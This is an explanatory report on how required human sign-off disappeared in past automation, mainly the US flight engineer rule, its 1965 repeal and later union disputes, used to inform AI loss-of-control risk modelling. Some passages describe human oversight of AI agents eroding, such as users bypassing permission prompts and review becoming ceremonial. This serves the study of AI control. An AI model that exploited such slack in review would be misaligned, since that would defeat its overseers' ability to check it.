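# How human sign-off was removed in past automation: flight engineers, trading floors and credit decisions

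## What human sign-off is and how its removal can be dated

Human sign-off is something a person must do before an action may take effect. It can be an approval, a certification, or doing the step by hand. Several industries used to depend on it. Large airliners carried a flight engineer, a third crew member who worked the fuel, electrical and pressurisation systems. At the New York Stock Exchange, a floor dealer called the specialist was responsible for quoting and matching trades in a given stock. Banks had people read loan applications before lending any money. Machines now do most of this alone. Mortgage lenders, for example, rely on automated underwriting systems, software that rates a loan application and indicates whether it may proceed without manual credit review. For a time, benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia let software decide, with little or no human check, whether people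 owed money back.

Did these human roles end through decisions that someone can date and attribute, or through gradual change that nobody decided as a whole? The answer matters for estimating the risk of losing control over AI, because the standard method requires events to analyze, and one widely discussed account of that loss contains none.

The method is the event-based risk model, which builds the probability of a bad outcome from the probabilities of separate, defined events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace its large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first mishap and branches forwards,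 with a probability at every branch. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, carry the idea over to AI with a product of three terms:

$$\text{risk} = f \times p \times H$$

Here *f* is how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, *p* is the probability that it then runs to the end, and *H* is the harm if it does. Suppose a sequence has three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each given that the step before it succeeded. Then *p* is 0.02, and ten attempts a year would produce one completed sequence every five years on average. Each step has to be something that either happens or doesn't.

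Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose control to AI through many small transfers of tasks and decisions, with no single takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes its mechanism. The hypothesis fits the formula badly. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set fault and event trees aside partly because both assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may lack. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse risks that cascade over time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event, but still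 draws a pathway in which the event is "AI displaces human labour". Nobody could date that event. Past automation also displaced human labour, but it left archives, so one can check whether "gradual" there meant a long series of decisions or no decisions at all.

### Approving, operating and monitoring

A person working with a machine may be there to approve what it proposes, to operate part of it, or to monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. The flight engineer operated and monitored aircraft systems, while the mortgage underwriter decided whether to approve loans. An airline that drops the engineer has to reassign or automate the work of setting switches and watching gauges, but a lender that drops the underwriter loses the person who could turn down a particular loan.

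Approving and monitoring are easy to confuse, and Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them well in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. An approver is someone whose approval the process needs, while a monitor can override a process that otherwise runs by itself. Older scales of automation put "the computer acts if the human approves" one level below "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", as if the two differed only by degree. But if the human falls asleep, nothing happens under the first rule, while everything goes through under the second.

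Sign-off here covers approving and operating by hand. It excludes monitoring, but a rule can still demand a monitor, so this report also uses a wider term, "required human role". This is any human post or task that a law, exchange rule, contract or company policy demands, whether or not it includes sign-off. A company can therefore turn a gate into a switch without cutting any posts, which makes headcount poor evidence about control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes this change as the usual course of automation, which moves people from operating to supervising, and includes airliner autopilots among its examples.

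Both functions have long histories. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the modern phrase "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the human's role is to prevent unintended harm, and partly to the debate on autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise consequential acts. One person can do both at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. Whether the driver is "in control" of that car depends on which decision is meant.

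### Five questions to ask of each case

1. What required the human: a law, a contract, an exchange rule, a company policy, or only habit?
2. Which dated document ended the requirement?
3. Who could have refused?
4. Did the decision open a practice or ratify one?
5. How fast was uptake?

Who can end a sign-off requirement, and what record that leaves, depends on where the requirement comes from. A statutory requirement ends with a dated repeal by the legislature, while a habit can lapse without any record. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, has examples from both ends of this range. An interviewee from the energy industry expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. In defence surveillance, national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, regardless of confidence in the technology. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*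 (2026) finds it unclear which consequential decisions frontier AI companies commit to leaving to humans however capable their systems become.

A document counts as a dated decision if it is a rule, award (an arbitrator's ruling), order or company policy that ends or narrows a required human role and has a known date and author. The date means less if nobody could have said no, so refusal is a separate question. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem when they pieced together how a typical AI developer governs its own use of coding agents. The public documents name someone with authority to widen deployment but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. The finding covers only published frameworks, and such a person may well exist inside the companies.

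An opening decision allows a practice that is not yet in use, while a ratifying decision approves one that is already widespread. Blocking an opening decision might stop the change, but blocking a ratifying one mostly leaves people doing the same thing against the rules. A recent change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks like ratification. Claude Code normally asked its user for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains why the company changed the default to a mode in which a classifier does much of that screening. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had already written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, 62% had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The new default ratified what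 those users were already doing, though it was an opening decision for people who still answered every prompt. Whether a decision opens or ratifies a practice therefore depends on how common the practice was the day before, so a case history needs to record that number as well as the date.

Uptake is the spread of an automated practice after a rule allows it, measured as a share of flights, trades or loans. It can consist entirely of private choices. For example, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. Coverage is the share of all cases in which a human still operates, checks or approves. If coverage collapses within months of a decision, the removal of sign-off can be dated roughly to that decision. If the collapse takes twenty years, the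 decision only made the change possible, and airlines, brokers or lenders carried it out gradually through their own purchases.

### One decision, many decisions, or none

Three quite different histories can lead to the same outcome, as an invented example shows. A lender receives 1,000 loan applications a month. Software rates each one, and company policy requires an underwriter to review every file before the loan goes ahead.

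Firm A issues one memo that exempts 90% of applications from review. Firm B issues a memo every month for 18 months, each exempting another 5 percentage points. Firm C issues no memo. Its underwriters still sign all 1,000 files, but they gradually come to read only about one in ten properly.

| At the end | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos on file | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Largest recorded step | 90 points | 5 points | none |
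| Files signed per month | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Files read per month | 100 | 100 | about 100 |
| Coverage on paper | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The removal of human sign-off at Firm A is easy to date. The memo has an author and a date, someone could have refused to sign it, and it could be entered directly into an event tree.

Firm B has a complete record too, but the decision to stop reviewing 90% of loans appears nowhere in it. The memos look identical, but their effects differ. The first removes 50 of 1,000 reviews, while the last removes 50 of the remaining 150, a third of all the human checking left in the firm. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same problem in software companies, where reviewers evaluate each change but nobody evaluates the cumulative result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening a machine's authority over one class of action at a time, with a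 written record of each transfer of control. Firm B would easily meet that standard, but somebody would still have to add up the memos to see how much review had been removed.

An analyst who gave each of Firm B's eighteen memos an independent 95% chance of approval would put the chance of all eighteen being approved at about 40%. But the approvals aren't independent, because a month without incident after the sixth memo is the best argument for approving the seventh. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is rarely justified.

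The change at Firm C was drift, a change in practice with no recorded decision. Its end state is nominal review, a human check that a rule still requires but that almost never changes the outcome. The underwriters are still gates on Baum and Laux's definition, because no loan goes out without a signature, however routine, but they are no longer overseers. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates ceremonial from substantive review in much the same way. It cites repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the machine's output is fluent enough.

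That can be dated roughly if the firm kept statistics. Say an underwriter who really reads a file overturns the software's recommendation 8 times in 100. At the start, Firm C overturns 80 recommendations a month. At the end, if the files that still get read are typical, it overturns 8, and the rate per signed file has dropped from 8% to 0.8%. The date depends on where one sets the threshold along that decline. The decline is also ambiguous, because better software would produce the same one even if underwriters still read every file carefully. Anthropic's figures have this problem. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans put to them and only 3% of single permission requests, which might mean that they approve the requests without checking them, or that most of the requests are harmless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests checking approvals against outcomes. If reviewers approve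 more and more without changes while later reversals also climb, the system probably isn't reliable enough to justify the approvals. For a lender, the equivalent warning would be a rising default rate on loans that the underwriters approved without changes.

Other writers use the word "drift" more loosely than this report does. Carlucci and colleagues apply it to a developer whose safeguards weaken over months as permission exceptions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and review requirements stay fixed while the volume of code grows. They inferred this pattern from public documents and have not observed it in a company. By the definition used here, only the fixed review requirement under a growing workload is drift. The exceptions and deletions belong with Firm B, because someone approved each of them and a log probably exists.

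A finding of drift is provisional in a way that a dated decision is not, because a lost memo can't be distinguished from one that was never written. The relevant document may also not mention review at all. If Firm C's managers doubled the number of files each underwriter had to clear in a day, that order had a date and an author, and it would be in the staffing plans.

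## The rule that required a flight engineer and its repeal in 1965

The first flight engineers were mechanics who travelled with the aircraft. In 1933 Pan American Airways served parts of Latin America that had little ground maintenance, so it put a mechanic aboard its Fokker airliners. He made or supervised repairs at outlying airfields and, because he held a federal mechanic's rating, formally signed off the aircraft as airworthy afterwards. Nick Komons, historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes these beginnings in "How Many Pilots?", a two-part history that began in the September 1981 issue of the agency's staff magazine, FAA World. He returned to the subject in a book, *The third man* (1987).

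The flight engineer's job took its later form in July 1940, when the airline TWA introduced the Boeing 307 Stratoliner, the first airliner with a pressurised cabin. The federal regulator had approved the aircraft for two pilots, but TWA added a flight engineer to take over manual work that pilots had traditionally done. At this point, only company policy required the role.

On a four-engine piston airliner, that work included controlling engine power and monitoring fuel consumption. After the war, pilots tried to show how heavy the workload was by counting the dials, levers and switches that needed a crew's attention. They counted 188 in the twin-engine DC-3, 343 in the four-engine DC-4 and 445 in its successor, the DC-6. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but Lockheed had moved 395 of them to a separate engineer's panel. That left the two pilots with 234, little more than half the number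 two pilots faced in a DC-6. The count is a crude measure, since an item that needs one glance per flight counts as much as one that needs constant adjustment.

Automatic devices took over some of these tasks early. By 1947 automatic carburettors regulated the fuel-air mixture, and new instruments measured fuel flow and displayed engine power directly. Jet engines have no carburettor. By 1961 the engineer on an early jet such as the Boeing 707 or the Douglas DC-8 monitored instruments rather than servicing machinery. Much of the remaining work was also easy to automate. For example, a cabin-pressure controller can follow a set schedule from take-off to landing without anyone turning a valve.

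### The 80,000-pound rule

Until 1948, federal rules required only a pilot and a copilot on domestic airliners, and the DC-6 entered service in April 1947 with a cockpit for two. Between 29 May and 13 June that year, three DC-4 accidents killed 145 people, according to *This Day in FAA History*, and on 15 June President Truman appointed a Special Board of Inquiry on Air Safety. Its head, James Landis, also chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the air safety rules. In August he suggested that the Civil Aeronautics Board hold hearings on whether all four-engine airliners in domestic passenger service needed a flight engineer.

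*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) summarises the October hearings. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, and the flight engineers argued that growing traffic, complex four-engine aircraft, constant attention to the radio and increasingly difficult navigation tired pilots and so led to accidents. The airlines replied that the engineer's old duties, such as repairing aircraft at isolated stations, no longer existed on domestic routes, and that the new instruments had, if anything, made the pilots' job easier.

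The manufacturers opposed a third crew member too, except Lockheed, which had designed the Constellation for three. The only airlines in favour were Eastern and TWA, which had both already committed to the Constellation. So the companies' views on safety matched the aircraft they were building or buying. But by the following summer, Eastern was supporting American Airlines' attempt to get the DC-6 exempted from the rule.

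The Board adopted that rule on 14 April 1948. It required a certified flight engineer by 1 December on any aircraft in scheduled service certificated for a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In October the Board narrowed the rule to four-engine aircraft. A 1931 rule had also used a weight threshold, requiring a copilot on aircraft of 15,000 pounds or more. But as FAA World points out, the workload depended on the cockpit's design, not the aircraft's weight. The lack of a flight engineer also hadn't caused any of the accidents. The DC-4, which was involved in most of them, weighed 73,000 pounds and so was below the threshold, although the regulator could still require an engineer on it case by case. Komons was writing in the house magazine of the agency that later repealed the rule, so he isn't a neutral judge, but these objections are hard to answer.

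The rule covered only three types of aircraft. The Constellation already had a flight engineer, and Boeing could still redesign the cockpit of its 377, which hadn't entered service. The DC-6 was the only one already flying without an engineer. In July 1948 American Airlines asked the Board to suspend the rule for the DC-6, conduct scientific studies and hold another hearing on the results. The airline argued that an engineer would have nothing to do, because the cockpit had no station for him and he would have to sit in the jump seat, a spare seat in the centre of the cockpit, out of reach of any useful control.

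The Civil Aeronautics Board refused on 5 October, with one member dissenting, and gave its reasons in its order, *Additional Crew Complement Requirements* (1948). The Board said the pilots had so many items to attend to in these aircraft that their capacity "may at times be exceeded", particularly when they were flying on instruments and also had navigation problems, bad radio reception or a complicated approach. In a fire or a malfunction, an engineer could do jobs that would otherwise take a pilot out of his seat. He could also take responsibility for seeing that ground crews properly fixed faults discovered in flight, and he would add to safety even from the jump seat.

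That last claim was convenient because it spared Douglas and the airlines the cost of rebuilding the DC-6 cockpit. It also created an odd role, a required engineer who could watch and warn from the jump seat but couldn't operate anything. The Board also declined to specify his duties or whether he should be a pilot or a mechanic, which led to years of conflict between the two unions.

The Board also promised in the order that if an aircraft in this class ever became simple enough to avoid the problems of the existing ones, it would "then modify its regulations accordingly".

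### Workload in place of weight

The rule lasted into the jet age and required a third person in the cockpits of the 707 and the DC-8. The Jet Transport Cockpit Study of 1964 turned policy against it. McLucas and colleagues, who credit the study to the Civil Aeronautics Board, report in a single sentence that it concluded the minimum crew should depend on operational complexity and the resulting workload. They don't say what measurements, if any, supported this. The study came sixteen years after American had asked for scientific studies.

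The FAA, which had by then taken over the safety rules, changed them in April 1965. The surviving text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight engineer* (1965), is section 121.387 of title 14. It keeps the 80,000-pound limit for airplanes whose type certificate (the government's approval of an aircraft's design) dates from before 2 January 1964. For newer airplanes, the need for a flight engineer "is determined under the type certification requirements of § 25.1523". "Repeal" is therefore a slightly loose word, because the new rule didn't remove an engineer from any aircraft already approved with one.

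Section 25.1523 requires the manufacturer to establish a minimum crew sufficient for safe operation, based on each crew member's workload, how easily the right person can reach and use the necessary controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. Appendix D, which the FAA adopted with the new rule, defines workload by listing basic functions, such as controlling the flight path, navigating and avoiding collisions, and the factors that make them harder, including the number, urgency and complexity of procedures. The current text also covers emergencies that lead to further emergencies, and the incapacitation of a crew member where the operating rules require at least two pilots. The assessment assumes flight on instruments unless the manufacturer wants a more limited approval.

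Under the old rule, the regulator set the crew for a whole class of aircraft, but under the new test the manufacturer proposes a crew for one design and the FAA judges whether it is enough. The agency believed that it could only accept or reject what the manufacturer submitted, and that it could not require a test of an alternative, such as the same cockpit with three people. A manufacturer that met the standards was entitled to its certificate. ALPA disagreed, citing a clause in the aviation statute that lets the agency require any tests it reasonably considers necessary for safety. McLucas and colleagues avoided the legal question by finding that the aircraft they were reviewing hadn't needed such a test.

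### How to compare two cockpits

To show that two people are enough, manufacturers rely heavily on task and time-line analysis. The analyst takes a phase of flight, lists the actions that the crew must perform in it, and places each one on a clock with a start and a duration. In its simplest form the result is a ratio:

$$\text{workload} = \frac{\text{time the tasks need}}{\text{time available}}$$

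Doing the same for an older aircraft with a known record gives a basis for comparison. The figures below are invented and cover one pilot during a ten-minute approach, split into two-minute blocks.

| Block | Older cockpit | New cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 64% | 53% |

The new cockpit is clearly easier on average, but in the fourth block its pilot has six seconds to spare out of 120, compared with 24 in the older one. A single unexpected radio call could use up those six seconds. ALPA raised this objection in the dispute over the DC-9-80, a stretched twin-jet that McDonnell Douglas wanted to certify for two pilots. The union argued that the analysis was meant to find peaks in workload, and that the average workload index it used would hide them.

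A more basic limitation is that the method measures physical effort, not stress or mental load. The manufacturers answered that nobody had a generally accepted, validated way to measure those. Automation tends to replace hand movements with watching, and a time-line of physical actions would show that as time saved, even if the watching was tiring or difficult.

ALPA's own method was worse. The union counted the duties listed in operating manuals and checklists, and concluded that the workload was significantly higher on the DC-9-80 than on three jets with larger crews. McLucas and colleagues objected that many of these duties fall before take-off or after landing, when crews are usually not rushed, and that a simple count ignores the pace and complexity of the work. The pilots' item counts of the 1940s had the same weakness.

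Douglas and the FAA also ran what they called a mini-airline. Their pilots flew the DC-9-80 on representative airline routes and dealt with dense traffic, late changes of approach, and equipment failures. They also handled simulated emergencies, including a pilot's incapacitation. Cameras and microphones recorded the cockpit, and the pilots rated their own workload. McLucas and colleagues judged these methods the best available at the time. They also concluded that the subjective opinion of experienced pilots might be the best way to decide whether a crew has enough time for its work. The FAA's test guide reserved a chapter number for minimum flight crew, but in 1981, sixteen years after the rule, nobody had written the chapter. Evaluators relied on Appendix D and past practice.

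The FAA had therefore replaced an arbitrary but easily checked number with a sensible criterion that nobody could measure very well. The resulting decisions weren't necessarily wrong, but they relied heavily on the judgement of a fairly small group of test pilots and engineers.

### The aircraft that came first

The FAA approved the first two jets under the new test, the Douglas DC-9 and the British BAC-111, in 1965 with little controversy. The Boeing 737 followed in December 1967, although arbitrators then required several airlines to fly it with a third pilot. The FAA certified the DC-9-80 in August 1980, and a presidential task force upheld the decision the next year. The DC-10, a later and much larger jet than the original DC-9, flew with a crew of three under the same test.

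Engineers at Douglas arguably made the decision to use a two-pilot crew before the FAA formalized it. In the October instalment of his history, also in FAA World (1981), Komons writes that the makers of the DC-9 and the BAC-111 had applied for two-pilot certification while the FAA was still considering the rule change. The DC-9's original certificate was based on the rules in force on 28 February 1963, so Douglas had probably applied more than two years before the repeal. The cut-off date in the new rule also reached back to the start of 1964.

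According to a story on aviation forums, Douglas deliberately kept the first DC-9s under 80,000 pounds so that they could fly with two pilots even if the old rule survived. This is plausible, but Komons's account of the DC-9 doesn't mention it, so it should count as unconfirmed. The story also depends on the old rule covering twin-engine aircraft. The October 1948 version applied only to four-engine aircraft, so it would not have covered a twin-jet of any weight. The 1965 text keeps the old requirement for earlier airplanes without mentioning engines, which suggests that the four-engine limit had been dropped by then, but it is unclear when.

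Even so, a cockpit designed for two did not guarantee a crew of two. The DC-6 had one in 1948, but the Board required a third person anyway. If the weight limit did cover twin-jets by the 1960s, keeping the first DC-9 light would have helped Douglas only for a while. By the mid-1970s it was preparing the Series 50, which was 44,000 pounds heavier than the original and could carry half again as many passengers. The two-person designs came before the rule change, but under the old limit Douglas could not have enlarged the aircraft that much without adding a flight engineer.

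The later approvals look more like Firm B's memos. McLucas and colleagues compared the DC-9-80 with the DC-9-50 and found that automation had changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge one new model, but if each model only has to resemble the one before it, nobody has to check how far the latest cockpit has moved from the first. McLucas and colleagues expected the pilot's role to change significantly over the following twenty years, and urged the FAA and NASA to develop better methods before it did.

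### Who ended the requirement

In the United States, a federal regulation had required a flight engineer since 1948. An FAA rule published on 29 April 1965 ended that requirement for new types of aircraft. The FAA could have kept the requirement in 1965. After the change, it could still reject individual designs, but on its own reading of the law it could not reject a two-person cockpit that met the standards merely because three people might be safer.

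The 1965 rule was only narrowly an opening decision. Two-pilot jets entered domestic service after it, but manufacturers had already designed them and applied for approval. The Board's 1948 promise also makes the change look less like a reversal. The Board had said what would persuade it to drop the requirement, and seventeen years later its successor decided that aircraft makers had provided it.

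Airlines were slow to move to two-person crews after the repeal. In 1980, fifteen years later, aircraft with two-person crews made up about 24% of the scheduled airline fleet and 42% of passenger departures, by McLucas and colleagues' figures. An airline could not use the new rule to drop the engineer from a 707. It had to replace the aircraft, so the use of flight engineers declined only as fast as airlines bought new planes. Because a type certificate sets only a minimum crew, a union could also still bargain for a third person in a cockpit that the FAA had approved for two.

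## Union contracts, arbitration and the 1981 task force on two-person crews

From the end of 1967, a US airline could legally fly the Boeing 737 with two pilots. United Airlines took delivery of its first 737 in February 1968 but had to fly the type with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The FAA had set only a minimum crew size, and United's larger crew resulted from bargaining with its pilots and from arbitration when the two sides couldn't agree.

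Federal labour law made such terms slow to change. Under the Railway Labor Act, which has covered airlines since 1936, a company that wants to change a contract must give at least thirty days' written notice and negotiate. If the talks fail, the National Mediation Board, the agency that administers the act, can mediate for as long as it chooses. If mediation fails too, the board must urge both sides to accept arbitration, which either may refuse. Another thirty days must then normally pass. During all this time the airline may not change pay, rules or working conditions, as the National Mediation Board (1961) explained in its annual report. An airline whose contract required a third pilot therefore had to keep one until these steps were exhausted, and the pilots could then strike.

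### Who sat in the third seat

Pilots and flight engineers had separate unions, and both wanted the third seat. When the pilots' union, ALPA, struck American Airlines during the 1958 holidays, Time's *Labor Flights Canceled* reported that a main issue was whether the third man in a jet cockpit should be a pilot or a flight engineer. Eastern Air Lines had jets with three pilots and an engineer in the cockpit. By 1962 its engineers were in a dispute over a proposal to drop one of the four, as Judge Cutter noted in a later lawsuit. They struck on 23 June. Federal appeals judge J. Skelly Wright described the strike as essentially a fight between the two unions over who would represent cockpit crews.

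The most important ruling in this dispute concerned United. ALPA had asked the National Mediation Board to treat everyone on United's flight deck as one "craft or class", the unit whose members vote together for a single union. The Board referred the question to a neutral three-person committee, which sat for 40 days and collected 5,121 pages of testimony. On 17 January 1961 the committee decided that pilots, copilots and flight engineers were one craft. It relied mainly on how jet crews worked together and on United's programme for training its engineers as pilots. In the election that followed, ALPA won by 1,682 votes to 58.

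The engineers' union sued, arguing that the ruling had left a minority with no real choice of representative. It also complained that the committee's chairman had watched a crew from a United cockpit during a private trip, without the union present. In *Una Chapter v. Nat'l Mediation Bd* (1961), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that courts could not review the National Mediation Board's choice of craft, and that the union hadn't shown that the chairman's flight harmed it.

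Strictly, this ruling decided only who would vote together, though McLucas and colleagues summarise it as a decision about who would occupy the third seat. As a result, the pilots' union now bargained for all three seats at United, where the engineers were already learning to fly. By the time the 737 arrived, the argument was about a third pilot. At United, flight engineering as a separate trade had lost ground to pilots before any machine replaced it.

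### Five outcomes for one aircraft

The 737's cockpit was designed for a crew of two, but United's pilots wanted three. After an evaluation from 1968 to 1970, arbitrators found that two should eventually be enough, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. They required three for the length of the next contract. Western, Wien and Frontier also accepted three, although the award didn't bind them.

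| Year | Airline | Who decided | Crew | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | United | Arbitration panel | Three | Extra safety while the 737 was new |
| 1971 | Aloha | Arbitrator | Two | Light traffic and fair weather |
| 1973 | Wien | Arbitrator | Three | Conditions closer to United's than to Aloha's |
| 1976 | Frontier | Company and pilots | Two | New contract |
| 1979 | Wien | Company and pilots, on an emergency board's advice | Two | Compromise to end a strike |

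The arbitrator in the Aloha case approved two pilots for that airline but endorsed three for other 737 operations in the United States. In 1973, Wien's arbitrator compared the airline with Aloha and United and found it closer to United. The comparison was sensible because Wien flew in Alaska, but it turned the 1970 United award into a standard for another airline, even though the United panel had justified that award by the newness of the aircraft. United kept three-person crews until 1981.

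The Wien dispute was the longest. McLucas and colleagues attribute the 1977 strike to the company's decision to cut the 737's crew to two, but *Report to the President by the Emergency Board No. 95-504* (1979) describes a broader dispute. The old contract had expired in November 1976, and the two sides disagreed about pay, pensions and many working rules. The pilots also objected to a "hire-fire practice" that had damaged some pilots' seniority. They walked out on or about 7 May 1977. Wien hired replacements and kept flying most of its routes for the next 21 months.

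In the Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978, Congress ordered the President to appoint an emergency board for the Wien strike alone, although such boards normally sit before a strike begins. Its members, two arbitrators and a former senator, heard weeks of testimony and then declined to say whether a 737 needed a third pilot. They wrote that distinguished arbitrators had already examined the question several times and that the parties had been short of time to present their evidence. They nevertheless urged that Wien's 737s, and no others, fly with two pilots as a practical compromise.

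The board proposed removing the third pilot as part of a package that both sides had to accept without changes. The strikers would get their jobs back ahead of the replacements, and a 737 captain with twelve years' service would earn a guaranteed $5,050 a month from March 1979, rising by 7% a year. Both sides had accepted by 8 February 1979. Wien's third pilot was therefore traded for jobs and pay, on the recommendation of a board that had expressly avoided the safety question. The board also wrote that "the realities of certain operational practices must be confronted", which may mean that the replacement crews were already flying with two pilots and that the settlement ratified the practice.

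United and Western were now the only US airlines flying the 737 with three-person cockpit crews. Each of the five outcomes has a date and parties who could have refused, but each covered only one airline. The outcomes also influenced one another, so an analyst could not treat them as five independent chances to keep the third pilot.

### A task force instead of a strike

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots, and ALPA objected strongly. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the government named a task force after an agreement with the union that averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. President Reagan's memorandum of 5 March gives a more administrative reason, compatible with the first: the FAA would ordinarily handle such questions but had neither an Administrator nor a Deputy Administrator at the time.

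President Reagan asked the task force to review the FAA's decision on the DC-9-80 and to recommend, within 120 days, whether two people could safely fly the next generation of jets, including Boeing's 757 and 767. Its chairman, John McLucas, had been Secretary of the Air Force and had also led the FAA, whose decision he was now reviewing. The other members were Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's Inspector General. None of the three worked for an airline, an aircraft manufacturer or a pilots' union. Most of their technical staff came from NASA and the Air Force.

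The task force held ten days of public hearings in May. Only its members, their staff and a speaker's own representative could question the speaker, so ALPA and Boeing could not cross-examine each other. The members also rode in cockpits, visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe, and tried the 767's systems in a simulator.

On 2 July the task force reported unanimously that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that the FAA had certified it properly. It said only that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could "potentially" be safe with two, because none of them had yet gone through certification. It found that safety did not justify a third crew member on any of these aircraft. It also found that an aircraft's size alone did not justify a larger crew, even on long flights, provided that particularly long flights carried relief crews.

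### The safety record

Airlines had been flying jets with two-person and three-person crews for more than 14 years, and both sides of the dispute had accident statistics. Boeing claimed that two-person jets had significantly fewer accidents. The FAA had also found a lower rate for them, but only after excluding accidents in which the crew could have played no part. McLucas and colleagues found that the FAA had applied its criteria inconsistently. They reapplied the criteria and excluded another 50 accidents, which made the two-person rate slightly higher than the three-person rate, though not significantly. ALPA complained that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents, but then added turboprops with poor records to the two-person group in its own comparison.

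So the task force started again with 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It counted 74 as crew-related, meaning the National Transportation Safety Board had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
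| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first comparison was statistically significant, and most of that gap came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which are weak evidence about the cockpit. The last row favours crews of three, but the two kinds of aircraft flew different routes. Dividing the departure rates by the hourly rates gives an average flight of about 56 minutes for two-person crews and 1 hour 49 minutes for three-person crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so an hourly rate makes aircraft that take off and land more often look less safe, and a rate per departure is fairer.

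Even then the numbers are small. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. The ratio of the two rates per departure is 0.84, and a rough 95% interval around it is:

$$0.84 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/23 + 1/51}} \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 1.4$$

The record was therefore compatible with two-person crews having anywhere from half as many of these accidents per departure to 40% more. McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe". That conclusion goes too far, because their data can't rule out a moderate disadvantage. The data do rule out a very large one, which is useful to know about a practice airlines had already followed on 19 million flights.

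The best natural comparison was the 737, which some airlines flew with two people and others with three. The task force found no significant difference there either. It also went back to the investigators' files on the 74 crew-related accidents to learn whether another person would have helped, but none of the investigations had considered crew size, even indirectly.

Results for less serious incidents were mixed. Two-person crews violated air traffic control instructions slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant. They reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often. Those reports came from a voluntary NASA system that did not record crew size, and the analysts could work it out for only 86 of the 149 reports involving twin-engine aircraft.

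Near misses showed the opposite pattern, with three-person crews reporting 25.2 per million departures and two-person crews 15.1, but the rates per flight hour were almost equal. These reports were also voluntary, and a crew has to see another aircraft before it can report a near miss, so a better lookout could make a crew's record look worse. Mid-air collisions were too rare for a useful comparison. Airline jets had twelve in the 13 years to 1979, and in some the crew had no chance of seeing the other aircraft in time.

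### The union's case for a third person

ALPA argued that a third person gave an extra margin when the workload suddenly rose, though it generally didn't claim that jets with two pilots were unsafe. It accepted that better air traffic control might one day make the third person unnecessary. The Allied Pilots Association, which represented American's crews, took a middle position, basing its view on whether two people could do as well in their cockpit as a larger crew could. Individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

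The union's most concrete argument was that a third pair of eyes helps to avoid collisions. Some evidence supported this. In near misses that three-person crews reported and had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal share, despite having the worst view. An earlier study by United and ALPA had also found that the third pilot on a 737 spotted more traffic and more missed procedures than either of the others. McLucas and colleagues discounted that study because everyone aboard had a stake in the result. They also pointed out that the unions supported a side-facing engineer's panel, which would turn the third crew member away from the windscreen. To reduce the collision risk, they proposed improving air traffic control and installing electronic warning systems.

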